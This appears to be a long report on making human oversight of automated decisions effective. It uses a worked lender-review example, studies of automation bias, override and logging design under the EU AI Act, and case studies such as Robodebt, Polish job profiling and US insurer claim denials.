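In the meal experiment, participants who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Showing confidence levels did not stop the AI from misleading clinicians in the knee-scan experiment either.

A reviewer can read a confidence level in seconds, but she can't tell from it what to check. If the screen shows 80% confidence, she still doesn't know whether to doubt the salary, the debts or the address. The lender's review signal is more useful because it shows which two figures don't match. The confidence level can appear after she has judged the case, when it might help her decide whether to ask a colleague.

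### Why explanations can make errors more convincing

Explanations should help a reviewer spot bad reasoning, but they can also make a wrong output look well founded. The EDPS warns that explanations usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal when a case is beyond its capabilities. It cites the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation.

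At the lender, the explanation for the refusal might be "income too low for this loan". The applicant earns €36,000 a year, but the figure was misread and the model received €27,000. The explanation describes the model's reasoning accurately, but it uses the same misread figure as the output, so it is as coherent as a correct explanation. A reviewer who checks whether the refusal follows from the explanation will find that it does.

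Explanations are also more useful when they make the output easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the output took less effort than solving the task alone. If checking is just as much work, people have little reason to do it. The lender could show "annual income: €27,000" beside the line of the payslip it came from, with the employment start date highlighted, so that the reviewer could find the mistake in seconds. A chart ranking the model's 20 most important factors would give her more to read without showing her anything to compare it with.

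Another option is to change the form of the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested AI advice that recommended a treatment, listed options to consider, or listed options to avoid. The list of options to avoid had little effect overall, but when it wrongly advised against good treatment plans, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

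### Written reasons and "I can't tell"

Many organisations ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the system, which makes agreeing easier than overriding. If the lender did this, its reviewers would write about 61 notes a day and could avoid every one by agreeing. At 30 seconds a note, requiring one for all 300 flagged cases would take two and a half hours a day in total, but agreeing would no longer save any work.

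According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), giving reasons for acceptance or rejection is one of the prompts that can reduce overreliance, but too much friction frustrates people and can lower performance. None of the experiments above tested written reasons on their own, so the case for requiring them for both acceptances and overrides is mainly fairness to the person who overrides. The note should name a fact, such as "contract starts 1 April", because a reviewer can write "I agree with the score" without thinking.

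The reviewer also needs a way to say she can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people are less willing to withhold judgement when they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong. Having money at stake made them more willing to withhold it. The lender should offer "can't tell" as an option before it reveals the AI's output, and choosing it should send the case to a colleague.

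### Four ways to intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act lists several powers that overseers must have, but doesn't define them. For engineers, these powers differ mainly in when they apply and how much they affect.

| Intervention | What the reviewer does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Decides the case without using the output | A process that accepts a decision with no score attached |
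| Override | Replaces the output with a different one before it takes effect | Write access to the record that the next program uses, and priority over later automatic updates |
| Reverse | Undoes an output that has begun to take effect | A list of everyone who received it, and a way to correct each copy |
| Stop in a safe state | Halts the system for all cases | A control that works even if the system has failed, and a plan for unfinished cases |

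Reversal is usually incomplete, because some effects on the applicant are outside the lender's control.

The reviewer may also need to change the system's inputs or pass the case to someone else. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts both as interventions. Correcting the applicant's income is often better than only overriding the refusal of her loan. If the reviewer approves the loan but leaves the incorrect income of €27,000 in the file, another program may use that figure to set a lower borrowing limit.

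A full stop is the hardest of the four to get right. If a manager switched off only the scoring software, the 300 or so results already waiting would still go out over the next half hour, including any affected by the fault that made her stop it. In a safe state, the lender stops scoring, holds unsent results, and has staff decide urgent cases by hand.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people also need a less drastic option than a full stop. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic braking near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger it unnecessarily, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the function for a set time, after which it resumes and notifies the driver that it is back on. The lender could likewise hold for two hours every result based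 on part-year pay and let the rest through. A manager will use such a control more readily than a full stop. Herrmann supports the proposal with analysis and examples but did not test it. Herrmann also argues that if people keep making the same intervention, someone should change the system.

### When an override does not take effect

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. At the lender, the score is the prediction, "refuse" is the recommendation, the database entry is the decision, and the message to the applicant is the execution. An override has to reach execution, because a reviewer can change the entry without changing the message.

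This can happen in several ways. The message program may have copied the refusal at 10:00 and not read the database again. The applicant may correct her postcode at 10:15, which makes the system score her again and overwrite the reviewer's approval with a new refusal. Or a third program may already have acted on the first output, for example by closing her application, so that there is no open application left to approve.

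To fix the first problem, the message program should read the decision when it sends the message. For the second, the database should lock a human decision so that only another authorised person can change it. The third requires a list of all the programs that use the output, and each program must either wait for the review or accept a correction.

The reviewer also needs confirmation from the message program, the last step in the chain. "Saved" means only that the database accepted her entry. The screen should show "Approval will go out at 10:30; refusal cancelled" only after the message program has confirmed the change. If no confirmation arrives within the minute that the time budget allows, she should be able to block the message.

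### Keeping two reviewers independent

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second reviewer checks the first one's decision. In the parallel version, both judge the case without knowing each other's answer.

If two reviewers both have the lender's assumed rates and make mistakes independently, the result depends on what the lender does when they disagree.

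| Rule | Detection rate | False override rate | Corrected, of 72 wrong outputs | Spoiled, of 228 right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 5% | 50 | 11 |
| Either of two can override | 91% | 9.8% | 66 | 22 |
| Both must want to override | 49% | 0.3% | 35 | 1 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 78% | 0.7% | 56 | 2 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before an override lets more than half of the wrong outputs through. The third reviewer improves both rates, and would have to read about 52 cases a day.

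These gains shrink quickly if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer, which can anchor her as an AI output can. She may also assume her colleague read the file carefully, while he assumes she will catch anything he missed. If she caught only 20% of the errors he let through, the detection rate would rise from 70% to 76%, which would add about four corrections a day instead of 15.

If both reviewers see the AI's output before judging, they will both be anchored by it and tend to make the same mistake, even if the second reviewer can't see the first one's answer. The software should hide the output from both, prevent them from seeing each other's notes, and lock both answers before revealing either. Even then, a badly scanned payslip is hard for both reviewers to read, so the real detection rate will be lower than the table suggests.

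Double review also takes longer. If two reviewers start together, both finish within 22 minutes in 95% of cases, compared with 18 minutes for one. This raises the lender's time budget from 29 to 33 minutes, which no longer fits the window. If the second reviewer starts after the first has finished, the budget rises to more than 39 minutes. The lender should therefore reserve double review for large loans and hold those results until both reviewers have answered.

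### Training, authority and protection

EDPS guidance recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. The lender could use 20 old files, including some with part-year pay. It should also include files that the system decided correctly, because reviewers who practise only on errors may start overriding everything. Reviewers also need to know which mistake is worse, because a reviewer who thinks that a wrong approval is the only serious error will not look hard for wrong refusals.

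Training should cover what counts as good evidence from outside the model. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm, seemingly because they were better at picking out what mattered in information it lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although that predicted little. The sample was small, but it would still be sensible for the lender to train reviewers to override the model when an employment contract shows that a salary was misread, and not to refuse a loan because the application form is untidy.

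Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, among other things, and that effort and cost affect whether an intervention is feasible. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes eight plus a manager's signature, the reviewer has formal authority to override but little practical ability to use it. Agreeing and overriding should take the same number of steps. If some loans are too large for the reviewer to approve alone, the software should send those cases to someone who can.

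She also needs protection when an override turns out badly. Suppose she correctly approves 20 applicants who each have a 5% chance of not repaying. On average, one will default, and the record will show that she approved the loan. The refusals she wrongly left in place will probably never be noticed, because those applicants went elsewhere. If her manager looked only at defaults, she would learn to stop overriding.

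The lender should therefore judge each decision on what the reviewer knew at the time, and apply the same standard to agreements as to overrides. It should state in writing that it bears the loss from an honest, documented override. It should not set a minimum or maximum number of overrides, since a minimum would encourage false ones.

### One application, minute by minute

With these arrangements, the review of the applicant with nine months' pay could go as follows.

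| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The system produces a refusal. The software flags the case and hides the output and score from reviewers. |
| 10:01 | A reviewer accepts the case. Her screen shows the payslip, the application form and the reason for the flag: €27,000 on the payslip, €36,000 stated. |
| 10:02 | She sees that €27,000 is the total paid so far, at €3,000 a month. |
| 10:03 | She opens the employment contract, which the model did not use. It is permanent and starts on 1 April. Nine months at €3,000 is €27,000, and a full year is €36,000. |
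| 10:05 | After checking the debts and the loan amount, she records "approve". The screen then reveals the refusal and the income behind it. |
| 10:06 | She has found no new fact that would change her mind. She corrects the income to €36,000, overrides the refusal and writes "nine months' pay read as twelve; contract starts 1 April". |
| 10:07 | The message program confirms that it has cancelled the refusal and will send the approval. |
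| 10:30 | The applicant hears that she has the loan. |

The record keeps the reviewer's first judgement separate from the system's output and her final decision, so an auditor can see whether the output changed her mind, which in this case it did not.

The case would be harder if the contract were missing. The payslip total would fit either nine months at €3,000 or a full year with three months of unpaid leave. The reviewer would choose "can't tell" at 10:05 and ask the applicant for the contract. If it had not arrived by 10:29, she would hold the refusal, and the applicant would learn from the 10:30 message which document was missing.

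## Oversight on paper and in practice

The lender's reviewer has the payslip, has enough time to read it, and can change the decision the applicant receives. People or agencies were also formally responsible for the outcomes of the deployed systems below, but the checks on those outcomes lacked at least one of these three things. Several of the systems applied simple fixed rules instead of machine learning, which makes it easier to see where the human check failed.

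### Poland's profiles for job seekers

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes how a caseworker interviewed each person and matched the answers to fixed lists, one of which offered 22 possible obstacles to returning to work. The software then calculated a profile from these answers and registration data. About two thirds of people got profile II, which gave access to the widest range of support. About 30% got profile III, for people with serious difficulties, and job centres had little to offer them.

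The caseworker had the final say and could accept the score without giving reasons. In its judgment on the system, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), Poland's constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) noted that the score was not binding, but that a caseworker who chose a different profile had to put detailed reasons on file.

Caseworkers rarely overrode the software. Early statistics put the rate at just under 1 in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch, and *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts it below 4%. The labour minister told the court that people could ask for a new profile at any time, so there was no deadline like the lender's 10:30. But AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

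These rates don't show how many wrong profiles caseworkers let through, because nobody recorded what the right profile would have been. They also leave out cases where caseworkers chose the interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, which changed the outcome without counting as an override or requiring a written reason. The court found no complete data on overrides. In a 2015 survey of 35 job centres, some centres changed profiles fairly often and others almost never, even when they served similar numbers of people.

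Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to get profile III. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

The court struck down part of the law for a different reason. The government had used a ministerial regulation to set which personal data the system used, and those rules should have been in an act of parliament. The court found it lawful that people could not appeal separately against a profile. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019, so no court ruled on whether the caseworkers' oversight was effective.

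### Robodebt and the people who remained in it

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software compared the yearly pay in people's tax records with the income they had reported every fortnight while on benefits. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

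Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would average her income to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money. The law required the department to use her actual income in each fortnight.

Some summaries blame the absence of people. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who took the main message of the Royal Commission, the official inquiry, to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". The inquiry's own overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), gives a more complicated history:

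- Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.
- In 2015, the department ran pilots and a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled the cases, but raised debts from the tax data if the recipient did not respond.
- From 2016, most cases went through an online system, which the department designed to reduce human involvement and preferably remove it.

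The manual version was part of Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 (Australian Public Service Commission, *Part A*). It had people in the loop but relied on the same faulty reasoning. A former officer who worked in compliance in 2015 told the inquiry that managers were obsessed with performance targets and that staff who raised concerns were in effect told to shut up. Adding staff to the online version would not have helped much if they had worked under the same rule and targets. Losing the call to the employer mattered more, because that call could have shown when the person actually worked.

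In the online version, the main check was the recipient's own reply. The letters left out the compliance division's phone number to force people to respond online, and officers had instructions to send them back to the website. If people did not reply in time, the default was a debt, often with a 10% penalty. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the pilots, so the department could have expected the default to apply to most recipients. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaged income.

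People who did reply might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some confirmed the yearly figure, as the letter asked, without knowing that the software would then average it.

Staff could not always stop the automated process even when they knew about a problem. Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022) describes evidence to a Senate inquiry about a client with a brain injury whose file said that debt recovery was on hold. Staff confirmed the note but could not override the process. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the department had to hire short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise.

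The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission found the scheme neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal sent to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

The findings against individuals are narrower. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the inquiry had referred to the Commission. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. One of the two officials had intentionally misled another department while preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The Commission did not refer them to prosecutors, because key admissions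 could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

### Child benefit in the UK

A British case from 2025 resembles Robodebt. The tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records appeared to show that they had left the country for good. Many had been on holiday. Some had flown home through Dublin and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland, so British records showed only the outward journey.

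During its pilot, HMRC had also checked whether the parents still appeared in UK payroll records, but it dropped this check from the full programme. After press reports and complaints, it apologised and made two changes, neither of which required better software. It restored the payroll check, which gave staff a second source of information, and it began giving families a month to reply before it stopped the payments.

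### Claim denials at two US insurers

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. Its software, PXDX, compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they did not match, a doctor could sign the refusal as part of a large batch of refusals, without opening the patient's file.

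Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A patient whose claim fails may have to pay the bill, and Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software merely matched codes, mostly for inexpensive tests, and sped up payment to doctors. It also pointed out that the review came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. But this also meant that a doctor could take ten minutes over a claim without endangering anyone, so the 1.2 seconds came from the way Cigna organised the work. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over the practice go ahead, without deciding whether the reviews were adequate.

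The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns care that patients were still receiving. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the estimates to end coverage against doctors' advice. The news site STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that medical directors made coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

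The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of the refusals they appealed were reversed. Nobody can calculate from appeals alone how many of all refusals were wrong. At these rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every refusal without an appeal was right, to almost 100%, if they were all wrong. It is likely to be well below 90%, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case.

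In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This increase is better evidence of a change in practice, but it does not show that nH Predict caused the change or that the additional refusals were wrong.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because Medicare law took precedence over them. The families could continue to argue that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith and had broken its contracts, which promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the tool or the doctors decided when coverage ended.

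### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the shortage of time came from staffing and workload. A job seeker's profile or a bill for a past test can wait a day. But the UnitedHealth patients had a real deadline, because Medicare requires only two days' notice before coverage ends. In that time, a family has to learn that they can appeal and then file, while caring for someone who is ill.

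Output targets make the shortage worse. If a manager counts debts raised or days saved, a reviewer who stops to check a case appears unproductive. A target based on the system's prediction is especially harmful because it counts every override as a deviation, even when the reviewer is right. STAT's report about the 1% target is therefore one of the most serious allegations against UnitedHealth.

Organisations can **discourage overrides** without forbidding them. Polish caseworkers had to justify only their disagreements, and they expected trouble if one turned out badly.

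Reviewers often had no independent information. The old Australian reviews and HMRC's pilot both used a second source that could contradict the first, but both agencies removed it when they expanded. Reviewers need such a check to notice that the system is wrong, but it is an obvious place to save money because it takes staff time on every case and changes nothing in most of them.

The last problem is **responsibility without power**. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020 after the pandemic stopped exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was used, so even better-informed advice would have affected the grades only if Ofqual had acted on it.

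These problems reinforce one another, so fixing only one may achieve little. If Cigna gave its doctors ten minutes for each claim but kept the batch signature and showed them only the same two codes, they would have no more information for judging the claim than before.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, thinks the policies themselves are the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

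His first objection is that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggests that they mostly can't. His second is that such a policy can do harm even if the reviewer does none, because an agency can point to the reviewer when critics object to a flawed algorithm, and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his warning that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". They call the marketing version of this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and note that EU data protection law encourages it, because some of its safeguards apply only to *solely* automated decisions. Regulators know about this incentive, and the European guidelines described earlier warn against "fabricating human involvement" (quoted in *Consultation Meaningful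 Human Intervention*, 2025).

Poland is a good example of Green's second objection. The government could describe the software as advisory, even though it in effect made the decisions in many job centres. If the reporting about Cigna is right, doctors' signatures there similarly met a legal requirement without providing the medical judgement it was meant to secure.

Robodebt fits less well, but it shows that oversight by an institution can also legitimise a flawed system. The government was open about wanting fewer staff involved, so it did not use human reviewers to defend the scheme. Instead, it relied on the Ombudsman. Officials misled him, and in April 2017 he concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law.

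The first objection needs qualifying, because people can sometimes oversee an algorithm. In the experiments described earlier, some reviewers missed most wrong outputs, but the clinicians reading knee scans caught most of them. Green is still right that an agency should not assume that its staff can do the same, because the clinicians' success with scans is no evidence that a caseworker with a full waiting room will catch a wrong profile.

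### Making agencies prove it first

Green proposes a two-stage process to shift the burden of proof to the agency. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. Then the public or its representatives must be able to review that justification and approve or reject it before the agency uses the system.

This would have exposed several of the problems above. Australia's department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilots, in which most people had not responded. Poland's labour ministry kept its scoring formula secret until a campaign group won access to it in court, so outsiders could not assess it before launch. HMRC would have had to explain why it was dropping a check it had used in its pilot.

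But Robodebt also shows how such a process could fail. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, but the proposal it received left out the averaging and falsely said that the way the department assessed income would not change. A second approval based on the same document would have been just as useless. Green's proposal therefore depends on the agency publishing its legal advice, its test results and the rule the software applies, so that outsiders can check them.

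Requiring strong evidence for every small tool would also delay useful ones, and the existing human process may be worse than the system that would replace it. An agency can't fully test its oversight before anyone uses the system, because reviewers may behave differently once the work becomes routine. A limited pilot with real power to stop it would be a reasonable compromise if the agency must publish the results and can't drop any checks later without a new test.

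### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, even if she had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company.

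Official blame for Robodebt eventually went to senior people, but that took a Royal Commission with the power to demand documents and question ministers, and it came more than three years after the scheme ended. In Poland, the prospect of blame was enough to make caseworkers a weaker check on the software. A caseworker who accepted a wrong profile could blame the software, but if she overrode a correct one, she would have to answer for it herself.

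Reviewers can still be responsible. A doctor who signs thousands of refusals without reading them has a professional duty to object, even if the employer designed the process. Responsibility should depend on what each person could have known and changed. By that standard, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who set the workload, the targets and the default, who are rarely named in the record of an individual decision.

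### Better institutions

Johann Laux accepts much of this criticism but does not reject human oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that organisations should assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and design oversight to guard against both, much as constitutions do for people in power. His principles include requiring overseers to give reasons, limiting their terms, having them decide in groups, dividing powers between institutions, and letting outsiders see and challenge the results.

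Some of these measures would have helped in the cases above. A rule that every decision needs reasons would have removed the Polish caseworkers' incentive to agree with the system. But groups and separate institutions are not enough on their own. Ofqual had a group of advisers, but they lacked power. The Australian Ombudsman was a separate institution but lacked honest information. An outside body needs both power and honest information, including the right to obtain documents directly rather than rely on the agency's explanation of them.

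The Royal Commission's proposals go partly in this direction. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, it recommended that the government publish the rules its systems apply, so that independent experts can examine them, and consider a body to monitor automated decisions. A smaller recommendation on the Robodebt Royal Commission site is that markers identifying a vulnerable person should no longer expire automatically, and that staff should have to contact the person before removing one.

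### Conditions that can be changed

Another reply to Green is that oversight fails under particular conditions, many of which an organisation can change. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all influence caseworkers' oversight. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention. Differences between job centres support this reply, because offices with similar caseloads overrode the same software at very different rates. Something local must have mattered, although the rates don't show which offices made better decisions.

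The division of responsibility in the EU's AI Act does not match these conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The supplier of the Polish software could have changed the screen, but it could not have given caseworkers more time or more tolerant supervisors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also warn that the bias is hard to prove in court when nobody knows what the right decision would have been, which was the difficulty in Poland.

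The EDPS's more practical rule is that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself and design the safeguards accordingly. Its example is Durham, England, where police officers formally made the decision but frequently followed the recommendation of a tool that predicted reoffending. Under this rule, a deployer could no longer defend a system just by saying that a person makes the final decision.

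An organisation may not be willing to change the conditions. HMRC restored its payroll check within weeks, once the errors had become an embarrassment. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers reported similar errors. Its savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the budget package that included it was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms that followed protect individuals' rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm.

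The lender has a milder version of this conflict, because a wrong refusal harms the applicant much more than it harms the lender. The lender could fix every condition in this section and still have a reason to let them deteriorate in a bad year, unless someone outside the lending department can see the results and insist on a change.

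## Testing and recording whether oversight works

An outsider can insist on a change at the lender only if the results show a problem. The most useful result is how many of the day's 120 wrong outputs staff correct before applicants learn the decision. To measure this, the lender needs a record of each decision and test cases whose right answers it already knows.

### Checklists and empirical tests

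*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways of checking whether a firm meets Article 14. In one, an auditor uses a checklist, and might ask whether the overseers know that they tend to trust AI outputs too much, whether their training covered the system's limitations, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but the lender could pass all three checks even if its reviewers approved every refusal without reading it.

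In an empirical test, overseers supervise the system for a set period while researchers check whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override accurately. This costs much more, because the firm needs people who can design and interpret such studies, and often needs several studies to reach a reliable conclusion. A result from one workplace also may not hold in another. For some harms, researchers have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

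The paper suggests combining the two methods, for example by adding an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear. That rule would miss the lender, whose checklist result would be clear even though its detection rate was unknown. It would be better to use the checklist to find faults that can be found without an experiment, such as a missing stop button, and then run a small empirical test on every firm that passes. For the lender, this could mean putting known errors in the queue and counting how many its reviewers correct.

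The paper also warns that without concrete standards, a firm could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. Before it runs the test, the lender can guard against this by writing down the lowest detection rate it will accept.

### What training records leave out

Article 14 concerns what an overseer can do, but a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as a record that the firm assigned and trained someone. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override, and adds that this ability fades when the system is good. A reviewer who passed a course in January may have agreed with thousands of correct outputs by June, but her certificate will look the same. The certificate also doesn't show whether she had time to open the file or whether her screen included the payslip.

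Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a provider can certify the ability only by promising to pay when oversight fails. The payment has to be larger if failures are hard to prove. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant €1,000 and only one in ten such refusals is discovered, the provider would have to promise €10,000 for each discovered refusal to cover applicants' losses on average. In the lender's case, the share discovered may be even lower, since few refused applicants would find out that the software had misread their pay.

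Where someone can test reviewers with known errors, a regulator can verify their ability to catch errors better than a customer can. The argument depends on the opposite claim, which is too pessimistic in such cases. Anthropic used such a test to measure how often its testers stopped dangerous commands, without waiting for real damage.

### What to record for each decision

The lender should record enough about each flagged case for someone else to reconstruct the review months later. For the applicant with nine months' pay, the record would look like this.

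| Item | Entry | What the lender can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal, with the score and model version | Whether errors rose after an update |
| Signal and reason | €27,000 on the payslip, €36,000 on the form | Which signals find real errors |
| Reviewer | Her name and the largest loan she may approve | Whether she had the authority to decide |
| Times | Flagged 10:00, accepted 10:01, judged 10:05, overridden 10:06 | Where cases lose time |
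| Screen contents | Payslip and form from 10:01, contract from 10:03, output from 10:05 | Whether she could have found the error |
| Action | Approved, income corrected, reason written | Whether the output changed her mind |
| Effect | Change confirmed 10:07, approval sent 10:30 | Whether the override took effect in time |

Firms tend not to record what the reviewer saw on the screen. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but not what the clinician saw or which version of the model was running. The lender can't rely on the applicant's file as a record of what was on the screen. If the applicant uploads a corrected form at 10:15, the file no longer matches what the reviewer read, so the software has to save the version the reviewer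 saw.

Another participant, Mototsugu Shiraki, proposes that the record also include the question the reviewer was deciding, what she was trying to protect, the limits of her authority and her reasoning. This would make it harder to invent a justification afterwards. But if it added two minutes to each review, the average would rise from six minutes to eight, and four reviewers could handle only 30 cases an hour. That is how many arrive, so the queue would keep growing. Software can record the limits of her authority, and a note naming the decisive fact covers most of her reasoning.

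The log also needs entries for things that did not happen. If a case expires before anyone opens it, oversight has failed, but a log of actions alone would omit that case.

A manager could use the times in detailed logs to rank reviewers by speed. The lender should restrict access to the individual times and use them mainly to find delays in the process.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. It does not expressly require the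 lender's log to name the reviewer or show what was on her screen.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A financial institution subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with its other financial services records, so its retention period may be longer. The July 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union did not change either article.

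Six months of logs is short for a lender. A refused applicant may complain after a year, and a wrongly approved borrower may take longer than that to miss a payment. But the logs contain the pay details of people who never became customers, and data protection law doesn't let the lender keep those indefinitely just in case. The lender could keep the full record for overrides, complaints and a random sample, and remove names and documents from the rest once any legal minimum retention period has passed.

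### Two draft standards for logs

Two related standards should fill in the details: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, the European standard that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and would provide the presumption of conformity.

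Both standards were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The European draft had entered its public enquiry on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards, and Smith wrote a week later that the international one had reached its final draft. CEN and CENELEC had planned to have the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026, but the catalogue gives publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then has to review each standard before citing it. If the dates hold, there will be about six months between publication and the start of the duties in December 2027.

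The 2025 version of CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which reproduces the international draft, describes a log entry as a time, a source, an event type, the data and a severity level. It gives a user override as an example of an event type and has a clause on logging triggered by human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the drafts, lists log contents such as error codes, failed operations and retries, most of which suit software faults better than reviewers' mistakes. For example, a reviewer who agrees with a wrong refusal does not generate an error code.

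The European draft has a similar gap, because a log could meet its definition of traceability without showing whether anyone read the payslip. The draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct how the *system* was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

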